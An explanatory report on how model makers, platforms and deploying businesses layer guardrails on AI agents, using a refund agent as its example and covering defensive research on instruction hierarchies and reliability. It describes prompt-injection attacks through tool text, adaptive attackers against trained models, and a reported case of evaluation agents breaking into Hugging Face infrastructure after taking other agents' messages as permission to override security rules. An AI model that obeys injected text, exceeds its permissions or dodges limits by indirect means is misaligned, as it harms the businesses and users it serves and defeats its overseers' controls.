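# Layered guardrails for AI agents: model, platform and customer controls, and where enforcement should sit

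## What are the three layers of control, and who sets each?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending an email, editing a customer's record or paying out money. A guardrail is any control meant to keep an agent within set limits, whether it advises the model or blocks an action. For many commercial agents, three separate parties write guardrails: the company that made the model, the company whose platform the agent runs on, and the business that uses the agent.

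An online retailer's refund agent, for example, answers shoppers' messages about their orders and can issue refunds. The maker of the model forbids helping with fraud. The platform gives the agent access only to the signed-in shopper's records. The retailer allows refunds under $500 within 90 days of the order. It also allows goodwill refunds, which it does not strictly owe, but only for credible complaints. These rules come from three companies that may never have discussed the agent with one another, and their wording does not determine what happens when the model gets a rule wrong.

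### One pass through an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent acts through its harness, the ordinary software that runs the model in a loop and carries out its tool calls. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* similarly defines it as the software environment around a model that manages data retrieval, executes tools and feeds back the results. But *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "harness" to mean the instructions and guardrails a model works under, not the program that runs the loop.

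Say a shopper writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The harness sends the model the retailer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the shopper's message and a schema for each available tool, which describes the tool's name, purpose and arguments. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, which lists issuing refunds among its example tools, OpenAI's software inserts the schemas into the system message, so the model receives the tool descriptions as text too. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run a function with named arguments. In this case, it requests the refund function with an order number and an amount of $60. No money moves until the harness extracts the arguments and runs the retailer's refund code. The harness then adds the outcome to the conversation, again as text, and sends it all back to the model,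 which either proposes another call or writes the shopper a reply.

Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* states that "the model never runs anything." Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that Claude sees only a tool's schema and its result, not the code that runs. The retailer can therefore put a rule inside the refund code, and the rule will apply whether or not the model is told about it. A gate is a check that allows or blocks a tool call after the model proposes it and before it takes effect.

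Developers can also limit what the model can propose. OpenAI advises against making a model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If the shopper has picked an order from a menu, ordinary code should supply the order number, and the refund function should not take it as an argument. The model then cannot pick the wrong order, whatever instructions it receives. OpenAI's "strict mode" only makes calls fit the schema, so a request for $5,000 still passes if the schema accepts any number.

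Anthropic runs tools such as web search and code execution on its own servers, and the operation has normally finished by the time the business's software receives the response. The business therefore cannot add its own check before each call, but it can leave these tools switched off.

The retailer's instructions, the shopper's story and tool results all reach the model as text. This creates the characteristic weakness of agents, prompt injection, in which the model wrongly follows text in a message, document or tool result as an instruction. In Anthropic's example, an agent searching an inbox finds an email with instructions to forward the last ten messages to an attacker. Model makers train models to prioritize instructions by source, an ordering called an instruction hierarchy, but training only makes a model tend to follow that ordering, and the software does not enforce it.

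### Who writes, changes and sees each layer

The supply chain behind an agent can include more than three companies. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes model developers, platform providers, tool suppliers, application builders, deployers and end users. IMDA separated platform providers from application builders only in the May 2026 version, which suggests that platforms have only recently been seen as a distinct party. For the refund agent, the model maker, the platform and the retailer write the rules.

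The model's maker sets the model layer, which consists of training, built-in rules and the maker's own filters. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a typical set. A usage policy defines what people may do with Claude. Training teaches the model to decline to help with harmful illegal activities and to recognise attempts to create fraudulent content. Other models monitor conversations for violations, and Anthropic can warn or close an account. Only the maker can change any of these controls. Outsiders can read the policy and the test results that Anthropic publishes with each new model family, but they cannot inspect the training or filters directly. When a filter detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can also add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation, so the model may at times receive instructions that neither the platform nor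 the deploying business wrote.

The platform layer is the set of rules a service applies to the agents that many businesses build and run on it. The platform's operator writes these rules and can change them for everyone at once. Businesses can read the published policies, and they can usually adjust some settings and check logs of what their agents did. How much else they can see depends on the vendor. IMDA warns that it can be hard to learn what information a third-party agent draws on, what it infers from conversations or how it stores data. It advises businesses to demand disclosure and technical features such as logs of tool calls. If these are lacking, it recommends looking for another product or keeping the agent away from sensitive data.

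The customer layer consists of the rules that a business sets for the agent it deploys. When a retailer deploys an agent, the platform's customer is the retailer, not the shopper. The shopper is the end user, who talks to the agent but sets no layer. If a shopper writes that company policy entitles loyal buyers to $600, the agent should treat that as a claim, not as a rule it must follow. Shoppers do not ordinarily see the retailer's instructions, although IMDA thinks a business should at least tell users what actions the agent can take, what data it can access and what their own responsibilities are.

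One organisation can hold several of these roles. A bank that trained its own model, ran it on its own servers and deployed it for its own clients would set all three layers. The distinction would still be useful, since different teams would manage the training, the shared software and the instructions for a particular agent.

### Salesforce's scheme

Salesforce, an American business software company, publishes a scheme of this kind for Agentforce, its platform for agents. The platform provider and the model maker can be separate companies. The German technology site heise online reports in *Salesforce* that businesses can choose models from OpenAI or Anthropic or bring their own. The roles also overlap, because Salesforce builds its own models for particular tasks.

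Salesforce's *Explore Agentforce Guardrails and Trust Patterns*, a training unit for people who set up agents, begins with the policies that cover every product. The general acceptable-use policy bars customers from using the platform to spam or phish. A second policy, for AI, requires a human to make the final decision in legal or otherwise important matters. Salesforce can change this policy by posting a new version, and treats violating it as a material breach of contract. The platform guardrails also include "model containment policies", which can limit the types of data a model accesses.

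Product guardrails sit below the platform guardrails. Salesforce ships Agentforce with measures against invented answers and prompt injection, and with ready-made agents that have their own settings. For example, the customer's administrator defines when the sales agent may start work on a lead and when it may send email. The narrowest layer is the instructions for a single agent. Salesforce groups an agent's work into topics, each with a set of actions (the tools) and written instructions, typically in the form "Always…", "Never…" or "If x, then y…". The business's administrator writes or edits the instructions, usually with sign-off from its leadership.

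The policies belong to the platform layer, and an administrator's instructions belong to the customer layer. The product guardrails belong to both, because Salesforce supplies standard topics with instructions that the customer may rewrite. A single paragraph of an agent's instructions can therefore include text from both Salesforce and the customer, and anyone tracing a bad refund back to a rule would need to know who wrote that rule and when.

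Published lists of controls also need checking against the product. *What Are AI Guardrails?*, a marketing article by De Leon for Salesforce, lists data masking, which hides sensitive details before text reaches a model, among the controls that the company's "Trust Layer" builds into Agentforce. But Salesforce's training page *Meet the Einstein Trust Layer* says masking is currently disabled for agents, though available for other features such as suggested service replies. Neither page is dated, so the setting may have changed between the two. A retailer that relied on the first page alone could be counting on a protection it does not have.

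### Who sets a rule, and what enforces it

Outer layers of control bind more people, but they aren't necessarily harder to get past, because who sets a rule is separate from what enforces it. Salesforce's acceptable-use policy, for example, covers every customer. As a contract, it binds the retailer and gives Salesforce grounds to act against a violator, but it does not stop a tool call.

Software can enforce a rule in three main ways. The rule can be a sentence in a prompt, which the model reads and usually follows. A second model can apply the rule by reviewing the agent's inputs, replies or actions. Or the rule can be written in code, which is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same decision for the same input. IMDA draws the same distinction between prompt-layer, model-based and rule-based controls. Every party can use all three, even a business that deploys an agent without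 having its own platform. Google Cloud, for example, lets its customers write a guardrail in natural language or as code, or configure supervisor agents. Salesforce combines prompt instructions with toxic content detection and access controls.

| Who sets the rule | A sentence in a prompt | A second model's verdict | A line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Anthropic adds instructions when a user seems to be producing spam or malware | Classifier models at Anthropic flag breaches of its usage policy | On its own products, Anthropic compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with those of known child abuse material |
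| Platform | Salesforce uses prompt instructions to limit unsafe responses | Salesforce runs its own guard models to detect toxic content | Salesforce applies access controls, so users see only what they are authorised to see |
| Deploying business | An administrator writes "Never…" into an agent's instructions on Salesforce | A business sets up a supervisor agent on Google Cloud | A business supplies code that runs after the model's response on Google Cloud |

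The retailer's $500 limit could go in any cell of the bottom row. It could be a sentence instructing the model never to refund $500 or more. It could be a verdict from a supervisor model that reads each proposed refund and objects to the large ones. Or it could be code in the refund function that compares the amount with 500 and the order date with today's, and stops the refund if either test fails. The retailer sets the rule with the same intention in all three cases, but writing it as code forces the retailer to settle details that prose can leave open, such as whether a request on the ninetieth day counts as "within 90 days".

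For the refund agent's other rules, too, the best method of enforcement doesn't depend on who set the rule. Code works well for the platform's rule limiting the agent to the signed-in shopper's records, because it only has to match one identity to another. The model maker's rule on fraud and the retailer's rule on credibility both require judgement. IMDA recommends deterministic safeguards especially for higher-risk actions, but acknowledges that model-based ones can work best where fixed rules cannot easily define the risk.

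People enforce some rules without software. Salesforce's *Define the Agent Guardrails* follows an example company, a resort called Coral Cloud, whose AI council requires a safety review of every new AI project. Such a review can keep a badly designed refund agent from going live, but it can't block an individual refund once an agent is running.

### Defence in depth

The usual argument for having several layers is defence in depth, the information security practice of using several independent controls so that if one fails, another still works. Anthropic applies this to agents, saying that no single defence is enough against prompt injection and that even its several defences together don't guarantee protection. Safety therefore also depends on the tools, data and permissions that its customers choose to give an agent.

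The benefit of adding checks depends on whether their failures are independent. If three checks each miss one improper refund in ten and their failures are independent, all three miss the same refund with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If they all miss the same cases, the figure is one in ten, and the second and third checks catch nothing more. Real systems fall somewhere between. The chance that two checks both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first already has*. The value of the second check depends on that last probability, which can't be measured by testing each check separately.

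Two language models that read the same conversation may both fail for the same reason. If a shopper's made-up story about a smashed laptop is convincing enough to persuade the agent, it has a fair chance of persuading a supervisor model too. A check that compares the order date with today's date can fail because of a bug, a wrong database entry, or an administrator who typed 900 instead of 90, but not because the shopper is persuasive.

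A second condition, easier to overlook, is that the layers must cover the same failure. De Leon writes that if someone bypasses one check, another catches what slipped through, and also that different layers address different categories of risk. A well-built system can do both, but covering different risks does not ensure that one check backs up another. For example, an honest shopper who asks for $700 back on a faulty television is not committing fraud, so the model maker's rule does not apply. The records are the shopper's own, so the platform's rule does not apply either. Only the retailer's limit applies, and if the retailer has written it as a sentence in the prompt, an agent with three layers of guardrails has only one defence against wrongly approving the refund. The retailer could add a second by also checking the amount in the refund code.

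## What do the model maker's controls do, and how often do they hold?

A retailer's instruction to "never refund $500 or more" works only if the model follows it over a shopper's plea for a $700 refund. The model's maker trains the model to prioritize instructions this way, so a rule that a customer such as the retailer writes in prose is only as reliable as that training.

The maker's filters and usage policies operate outside the model. With the refund agent, a filter might flag a suspicious conversation and the maker might act against a fraudster under its usage policy days later, but training shapes whether the model proposes the refund in the first place. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likewise treats usage policies, monitoring and enforcement as separate from the model's own behaviour.

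### What the makers fix and what they leave open

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI published the current version on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document was revised because models that take consequential actions need good judgement where their instructions give no guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the new version's five organising values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

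Those values can conflict, so a business deploying the model will probably care more about the Spec's chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the order as root, system, developer, user, guideline. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October text with the previous version and found the order fundamentally unchanged.

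Root-level rules come only from the Spec, and no developer or user can override them. OpenAI keeps these rules few, and most are prohibitions. They cover contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, breaking laws and undermining the chain of command. Mowshowitz criticizes the new version for putting less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information and violating laws. System-level instructions rank next and come in messages from OpenAI. The developer level is for whoever builds an application on the model, so the retailer's standing instructions normally rank there, even though many products call them a system prompt. The shopper's messages rank one level lower.

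Much of the rest of the Spec consists of defaults, which apply until someone changes them. Only an explicit instruction can override user-level defaults, such as truthfulness, but context alone can change guideline-level defaults, such as tone. In OpenAI's examples, the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, because the policy against abuse is a low-ranking default, but a hard rule forbids helping a user make a bomb.

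One of these defaults, which matters for agents that pay out money, is a principle OpenAI added in September 2025 that an agent should prefer reversible actions and should minimise and disclose irreversible ones. The October 2026 version moves this principle from root to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the demotion, but relays an assessment from Anthropic's model Claude Opus that it changes nothing functionally, given what users could already do. A retailer that wants the agent to confirm every refund before paying should write that into its own developer-level instructions, which a shopper has no authority to waive.

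Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. Businesses that deploy Claude, which the constitution calls "operators", can narrow or widen its default behavior within limits Anthropic sets, and can decide how much latitude users get. They cannot override a few hard constraints, and they may not turn Claude against the users it serves. The retailer could confine Claude to questions about orders, for example, but could not have it deceive shoppers in ways that harm them.

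Both documents describe intended behaviour, and the models fall short of it. OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do. It also says that training can accidentally teach a model something that contradicts the Spec, and that no training covers every situation. It adds that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

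### How a model learns whose instructions come first

A maker teaches a model an instruction hierarchy by training it on many artificial conflicts between instructions and rewarding it for following the higher-ranking source. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI did this with a small model, GPT-5-Mini.

They rank four sources: system, developer, user, tool. Their definition of correct behaviour starts with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and goes down the ranking. The instructions from source *i* define a set Cᵢ of acceptable responses. If at least one response still in play also satisfies Cᵢ, the model keeps only the overlap:

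Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ

If no response satisfies both, the model ignores the conflicting lower-ranking instruction, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the retailer's instructions rule out refunds of $500 or more. A shopper can still ask for a reply in Spanish, which narrows the allowed responses further without conflicting with the limit. The model doesn't follow a request for a $700 refund, because the retailer has already ruled it out.

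The definition covers only conflicts between instructions, so it doesn't address false claims. If the retailer allows refunds for cracked kettles and a shopper lies about a crack, a model could follow the hierarchy perfectly and still pay the refund, because doing so doesn't conflict with anything the retailer wrote.

The ranking also has no separate level for a platform. In the team's prompt for a monitoring model, the later of two instructions with equal authority wins. So if a platform sends both its own text and the retailer's at developer level, the outcome of a conflict may depend on which comes later.

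Training a model to obey the right party is difficult for three reasons. The model may fail a test because the task was hard rather than because it obeyed the wrong party. Conflicts between instructions can be so subtle that a second model has to grade the responses, and the model in training can learn to exploit any flaws in the grader. The model can also score well by refusing everything that looks suspicious.

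Guo and colleagues dealt with these problems by using trivial tasks with hard conflicts between instructions. Each task has a high-ranking instruction, such as "Output must be valid JSON" or an order never to reveal a PIN, and an empty slot for a lower-ranking message. A short Python program grades the response. Some tasks combine two to six high-ranking instructions. Others involve requests that look forbidden but are allowed. For example, when the instructions state that a password is not confidential, a model that refuses to give it fails.

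During training, an attacker, a second model with no safety guardrails, fills the empty slot. It writes a message, tries it on the current version of the model in training, sees whether the grader passed the response, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning makes the behaviour in the passing answers more likely. The attacker isn't trained, but its attacks get stronger because it tests them on a model that keeps improving.

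Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The retailer's limit depends on how the model handles conflicts between developer and user, where robustness rose from 83% to 95% on one internal test. Robustness in conflicts between system and developer stayed at 86%. The score on OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection rose from 44% to 100%, but that test uses a fixed set of attacks. The score on CyberSecEval 2, an outside benchmark, rose only from 88% to 91%.

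People who could adapt their attacks did better than the fixed tests suggest. The team recruited 127 remote workers and offered a bounty, usually $510 for each combination of model and task type, split among those who succeeded. Attackers beat the original model on 36.2% of their tasks and the trained one on 11.7%. Only 0.4% of attempts against the trained model succeeded, but attackers made an average of 52 attempts per task. When the trained model also checked its own responses as a monitor, attackers succeeded on 7.1% of tasks. An automated attacker that learned also became steadily more successful against the trained model, though more slowly when the monitor was running.

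The training modestly reduced the model's win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%, and a score for how well users like its style, from 46% to 40%. The tasks that penalize needless refusal were essential. Without them, the average score on tests of over-refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

What a model learns also depends on which conflicts between instructions its training data includes. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, divide tasks into goals (what to accomplish) and constraints (limits on how), and found that neither IH-Challenge nor a comparable training set from NVIDIA contains conflicts between two goals. They built 9,544 such conflicts. In one, the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user's message asks it to swap upper and lower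 case in the system message. The correct response puts the user's message in tags, unchanged, without following the request in it.

After this training, two small open models kept much more of their normal performance when instructions conflicted. The ratio of their scores with and without a conflict rose by 34.3 and 19.4 percentage points on benchmarks of quite different tasks. In one of those tasks, a file the agent was reading contained an instruction to run an installation command. One of the models tried to run the command before training, but afterwards it summarised the file and asked before running anything. Chen and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the trained models, so the gains may be smaller against them.

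Whoever runs the model can also change its behavior without retraining it. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) edited the internal values that older open models store while reading a prompt. This raised how often the models obeyed the higher-ranking instruction from under 18% to as much as 92%. A retailer that uses a model only through a vendor's service has no access to those values.

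### How a high score can hide a weak spot

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, compares 32 configurations of models from several companies, with every scenario run five times. In one track, a user asks the model to break a rule in its system prompt. In the other, the user's request is innocent and the conflicting instruction arrives in text that a tool returns. For a simulated retail assistant, for example, the injected instruction is in a product description.

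Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Models averaged 84.6% against users and 69.6% against text from tools. The overall score weights both tracks equally, as well as the rule categories within each track, so a high score in one track or category can offset a low score in another.

| Model | Rule holds against user | Rule holds against tool text | Weakest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.3% | 97.2% | Format of the reply, against tool text: 87.6% |
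| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | Which tools it may use, against users: 81.6% |
| Grok 4.20 (R) | 92.7% | 61.2% | Which tools it may use, against tool text: 46.2% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% | Format of the reply, against tool text: 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 5.4% | Format of the reply, against tool text: 1.1% |

Grok 4.20 shows most clearly why each category needs its own test. A retailer that tested it only with pushy shoppers would see a score of 92.7%, almost the same as that of Claude Opus 4.6, but would learn nothing about how Grok behaves when a product description contains an instruction. Newer models have appeared since these tests, so the individual scores will become outdated sooner than the reason for checking each category.

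The categories also matter when a business words its rules. A $500 limit restricts an argument of a tool call, and models upheld such restrictions against users 91.5% of the time on average. They upheld a ban on one tool 89.5% of the time, a ban on all but some tools 70.4%, and a ban on every tool only 53.2%. A retailer that wants to stop the agent from acting for a day would do better to disconnect its tools than to tell the model not to use them.

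Models resisted injected instructions in tool text better when these called for unauthorised actions than when they called for unauthorised changes to the models' answers. Resistance averaged 94.0% for instructions to close other customers' support tickets, but only 45.4% for instructions to misreport what a tool had returned. Misreporting may be at least as dangerous in a refund agent, since an agent that reports an intact kettle as broken gives the retailer an apparently valid reason to pay.

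Firmer wording helps, but much more with some models than others. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses telling the model to ignore override attempts, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% in tests where users made those attempts. Detailed warnings about tool text raised compliance in the tool-text tests from 63.4% to 76.2%. With those warnings, Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite rose only from 31.6% to 35.2%, so the retailer can't tell from a low score whether better instructions will raise it.

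When the models passed, they had usually still done the user's work. In a sample of 10,000 successful responses to tool-text attacks, the model had fully completed the user's task in 79% and substantially completed it in another 17%. The benchmark is narrower than real use in that each scenario has only one user message, whereas shoppers may argue with an agent over several messages.

### Where obedience breaks down

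A model that pays $700 against the retailer's instructions may have failed in one of several ways, each needing a different repair. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) divide following instructions into three stages: finding the relevant instructions, resolving any conflict between them by rank, and carrying out the result. They gave conflicting instructions to three models that write out their reasoning, then had an evaluator model use that reasoning to identify the first stage that failed. They treat the written reasoning as evidence of the model's computation, but not as an infallible record of it.

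One experiment tested the effect of conversation length by placing zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system's rule and the user's conflicting request. Failures generally increased with the number of exchanges, and the kind of failure changed. On rules about the form of a response, most of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures came from not resolving the conflict when the two instructions were adjacent. With more conversation in between, its reasoning increasingly omitted or misstated the rule. A shopper who chats about delivery times before demanding a $700 refund would put the same kind of distance between the refund limit and the demand.

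In one failure at the last stage, the system's instructions contained a secret code and forbade the model to reveal it. When the user asked for the instructions as pseudocode, the model's reasoning included the rule against revealing the secret code, but the pseudocode it wrote still contained the code. Stating the rule more forcefully might not help in such a case, because the model had already found the rule and interpreted it correctly.

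Models are often better at spotting a violation than at avoiding one. Kariyappa and Suh gave Gemma-4-31B-IT a rule to answer only in English and later asked for French. It obeyed the rule in 61.7% of cases after one intervening exchange and in none after eight. When they asked the same model only whether the request conflicted with the rule, or whether a response broke it, the model was nearly always right. They therefore built monitors in which the model checks the conversation or its own draft. With GPT-5.3, these cut failures by 86% under fixed attacks, but by only 45% when attackers adapted. Results on fixed attacks overstate how well a defence will hold against someone who keeps trying, as the human attackers at OpenAI also showed.

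A failure to resolve conflicting instructions has already had consequences outside a benchmark. In 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing evaluation broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for information that might help with their test tasks. According to Chen and colleagues, some of the agents had mistaken messages from other agents for permission to override security rules in their system messages, even though those rules ranked higher.

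### Judgement without records

Despite these failure rates, the model layer is useful in cases that nobody foresaw. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an incoming email that asks when a company will release its next model. If the user has asked for a summary of the inbox, the email is information to report. If the user has asked the agent to answer new emails, the email is a request for disclosure, which may conflict with a rule against sharing project details. A filter that looked only at the email could not tell the two cases apart.

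If the agent refuses a shopper a $700 refund, the shopper might ask for two refunds of $350 on the same television. A check that looks at one amount at a time would pass both, because each is under $500, but a model that understands the purpose of the limit can refuse. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 Spec includes an extended discussion of following the spirit as well as the letter of instructions, and a new note against getting round restrictions by indirect action. A capable model can also recognise a safety problem and pass it on, for example when a shopper asking about a refund for a heater mentions that it gave off sparks, even if the retailer has written no rule about sparks. A supervisor model could do this too, though its judgement would also come from a model maker's training.

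The maker cannot supply knowledge of the particular business. OpenAI points out that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and rarely has information about the user's full situation or the safeguards that exist outside it. General training does not give a model this retailer's refund window, which was 90 days until the retailer shortened it to 60 last week. The model also has no record that the shopper with the cracked kettle already received a refund for it on Tuesday, unless the harness supplies one.

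## What can a system that varies from run to run promise?

Suppose a tester posing as a shopper demands a $700 refund for a faulty television, and the refund agent declines. The next morning the tester pastes the same message into a new conversation and the agent pays, although the retailer has changed nothing. The first test showed only that the agent declined that one time.

### Why the same request gives different results

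A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one by a weighted random draw, called sampling. If the model gives a 97% probability to the start of a refusal and 3% to the start of a refund call, about three runs in a hundred will start the refund call. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one unlikely draw can change everything after it.

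Developers can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same reply, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which an open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

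The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ gives 0 if the addition is done first, because rounding loses the 0.1, but gives 0.1 if the subtraction is done first. Thinking Machines found that the order of addition is fixed for any given batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, but changes with the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service. This contradicts a common explanation, that the order varies because parallel processors finish their work unpredictably. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the tiny difference in totals can change which one the model picks, so a shopper's refund could in principle depend on how busy the server is.

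The company then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 replies were identical. This made the model slower. A job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 in the faster of two deterministic versions. A retailer that rents a model through a vendor's service cannot make this change. It may not even control the temperature, since reasoning models do not offer that setting (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*).

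The other sources of variation are in the model's inputs. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton reworded the instructions for each task, changed the format of the tools and made tools fail 20% of the time. Most of the 15 models they tested coped well with failed tools and new formats, but they differed widely in how much a harmless paraphrase affected them. Tool results also change for ordinary reasons. An order that was "in transit" on Monday may be "delivered" on Tuesday, so the right answer may change too.

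Finally, the vendor may replace the model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash during question writing in the summer of 2026, but left it out of the results because Google had retired it before the final evaluation and was routing its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. If a retailer's software still requested the old model, the new one would have made its refund decisions.

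### Repeatable, predictable and correct

A system is repeatable if the same input always gives the same output. It is predictable if someone can tell in advance how it will handle a new input. It is correct if it does what it should. People often use "reliable" for all three, but Thinking Machines' fix provides only repeatability.

A fully repeatable refund agent might always approve a refund when a shopper writes that a kettle "arrived cracked" and always refuse when a shopper writes that it "has a crack in it". A retailer that tested only the first wording could not predict the refusal. The agent might also count the 90 days from delivery instead of from the order, and it would then approve the same late refund every time the retailer reran the test. Variation hardly matters, however, if an agent phrases every reply differently but never pays $500 or more.

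Repeatability is still useful, because engineers can replay a bad refund exactly and check whether a fix works. But each live conversation has its own order numbers, dates and wording, so the agent will seldom receive exactly the input the retailer tested.

An agent can be consistent without being correct. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency by running each task several times, taking the share of successes p, and computing (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds, only 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A task also scores 1 if the agent always fails, so a retailer has to read the consistency score alongside the accuracy.

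Their measure of predictability covers only whether an agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success. Recent models have become better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they succeed about 80% of the time. Predicting which particular tasks will fail is harder. Models have generally improved at this on customer service tasks, but not noticeably on the more open-ended tasks of a general assistant. A retailer that wants to send doubtful refunds to staff needs this ability, because good calibration on average does not identify which refunds are doubtful.

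### From one attempt to many

A business that handles thousands of requests needs to know how often the agent succeeds every time. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent,

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43), so it is more likely than not to fail at least once in eight attempts.

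Developers more often report pass@k, the probability that *at least one* of k attempts succeeds. That suits tasks such as mathematics, where someone can check several answers and keep a correct one, but not refunds, because a correct decision on the fourth attempt does not recover money the agent paid out on the first.

The two measures can differ widely on the same results. Kelly and colleagues run each question six times and calculate the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct. Suppose a model gets five of the six right. Any four runs include at least one correct run, so pass@4 is 100%. But only 5 of the 15 sets of four exclude the wrong run, so pass^4 is 33%.

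The pass^k for a set of tasks depends on how failures are spread across the tasks as well as on the average success rate. An agent that averages 90% might succeed nine times in ten on every task, which gives a pass^8 of 43%. Or it might always succeed on 90% of the tasks and always fail on the rest, which gives a pass^8 of 90%. In the second case, a retailer could find the tasks that always fail and keep the agent away from them. In the first case it couldn't, because the agent sometimes fails on every task.

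The same multiplication applies within a single job. An agent might take 20 actions to resolve a complaint, such as looking up the order, reading the policy, checking stock and writing to the warehouse. If each action complies with the rules 99.9% of the time, the probability that the whole job is free of violations is 0.999²⁰, or 98.02%. About 198 in 10,000 jobs would therefore contain at least one violation.

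### Measured consistency

*Humanity's First Exam* consists of 544 short questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, with the same task but different details. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also counted a family as passed only if a model answered all four questions correctly on each of four tries, 16 answers in all. By that standard, the same five models passed an average of 85.8% of the families.

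Small differences between models on single answers became large ones on whole families. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on single answers and by 29.4 points on whole families (63.0% against 92.4%). On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and half from questions that it got right on some runs and wrong on others. Making a model repeatable would remove only the variation between runs, and each answer that had varied would become either always right or always wrong.

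Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on a test panel had got wrong, so these percentages are not typical failure rates. Human testers answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time. Misread images caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, and the top nine models passed between 83% and 97% of the families without images. This is a reason to worry less about the refund agent reading an order record and more about it judging a shopper's photograph of a cracked kettle.

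The benchmark tests single answers without tools. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents that act, and ran every task five times. One of their two benchmarks, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, including refunds and changes to bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Across models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of research tasks for a general assistant. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can find more ways to carry out a task.

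Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. This is harmless for some jobs, but a refund agent protects the retailer only if it verifies the shopper's identity before paying.

On τ-bench, every model's most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. A language model did the judging, so these counts include any mistakes it made.

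### What a clean test supports

If a retailer runs 3,000 independent trials of its agent and sees no violations, it can claim with 95% confidence only that the true violation rate is no higher than about 0.1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in 3,000 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. A rate above that would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time.

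The true rate may be far lower, but the test gives no evidence of that. Its result is consistent with the agent described above, which complies 99.9% of the time and breaks a rule in 198 of every 10,000 jobs.

| Violation rate per action | Jobs of 20 actions with a violation, per 10,000 | Clean trials needed to rule out a higher rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,821 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 198 | about 3,000 |
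| 0.01% | 20 | about 30,000 |

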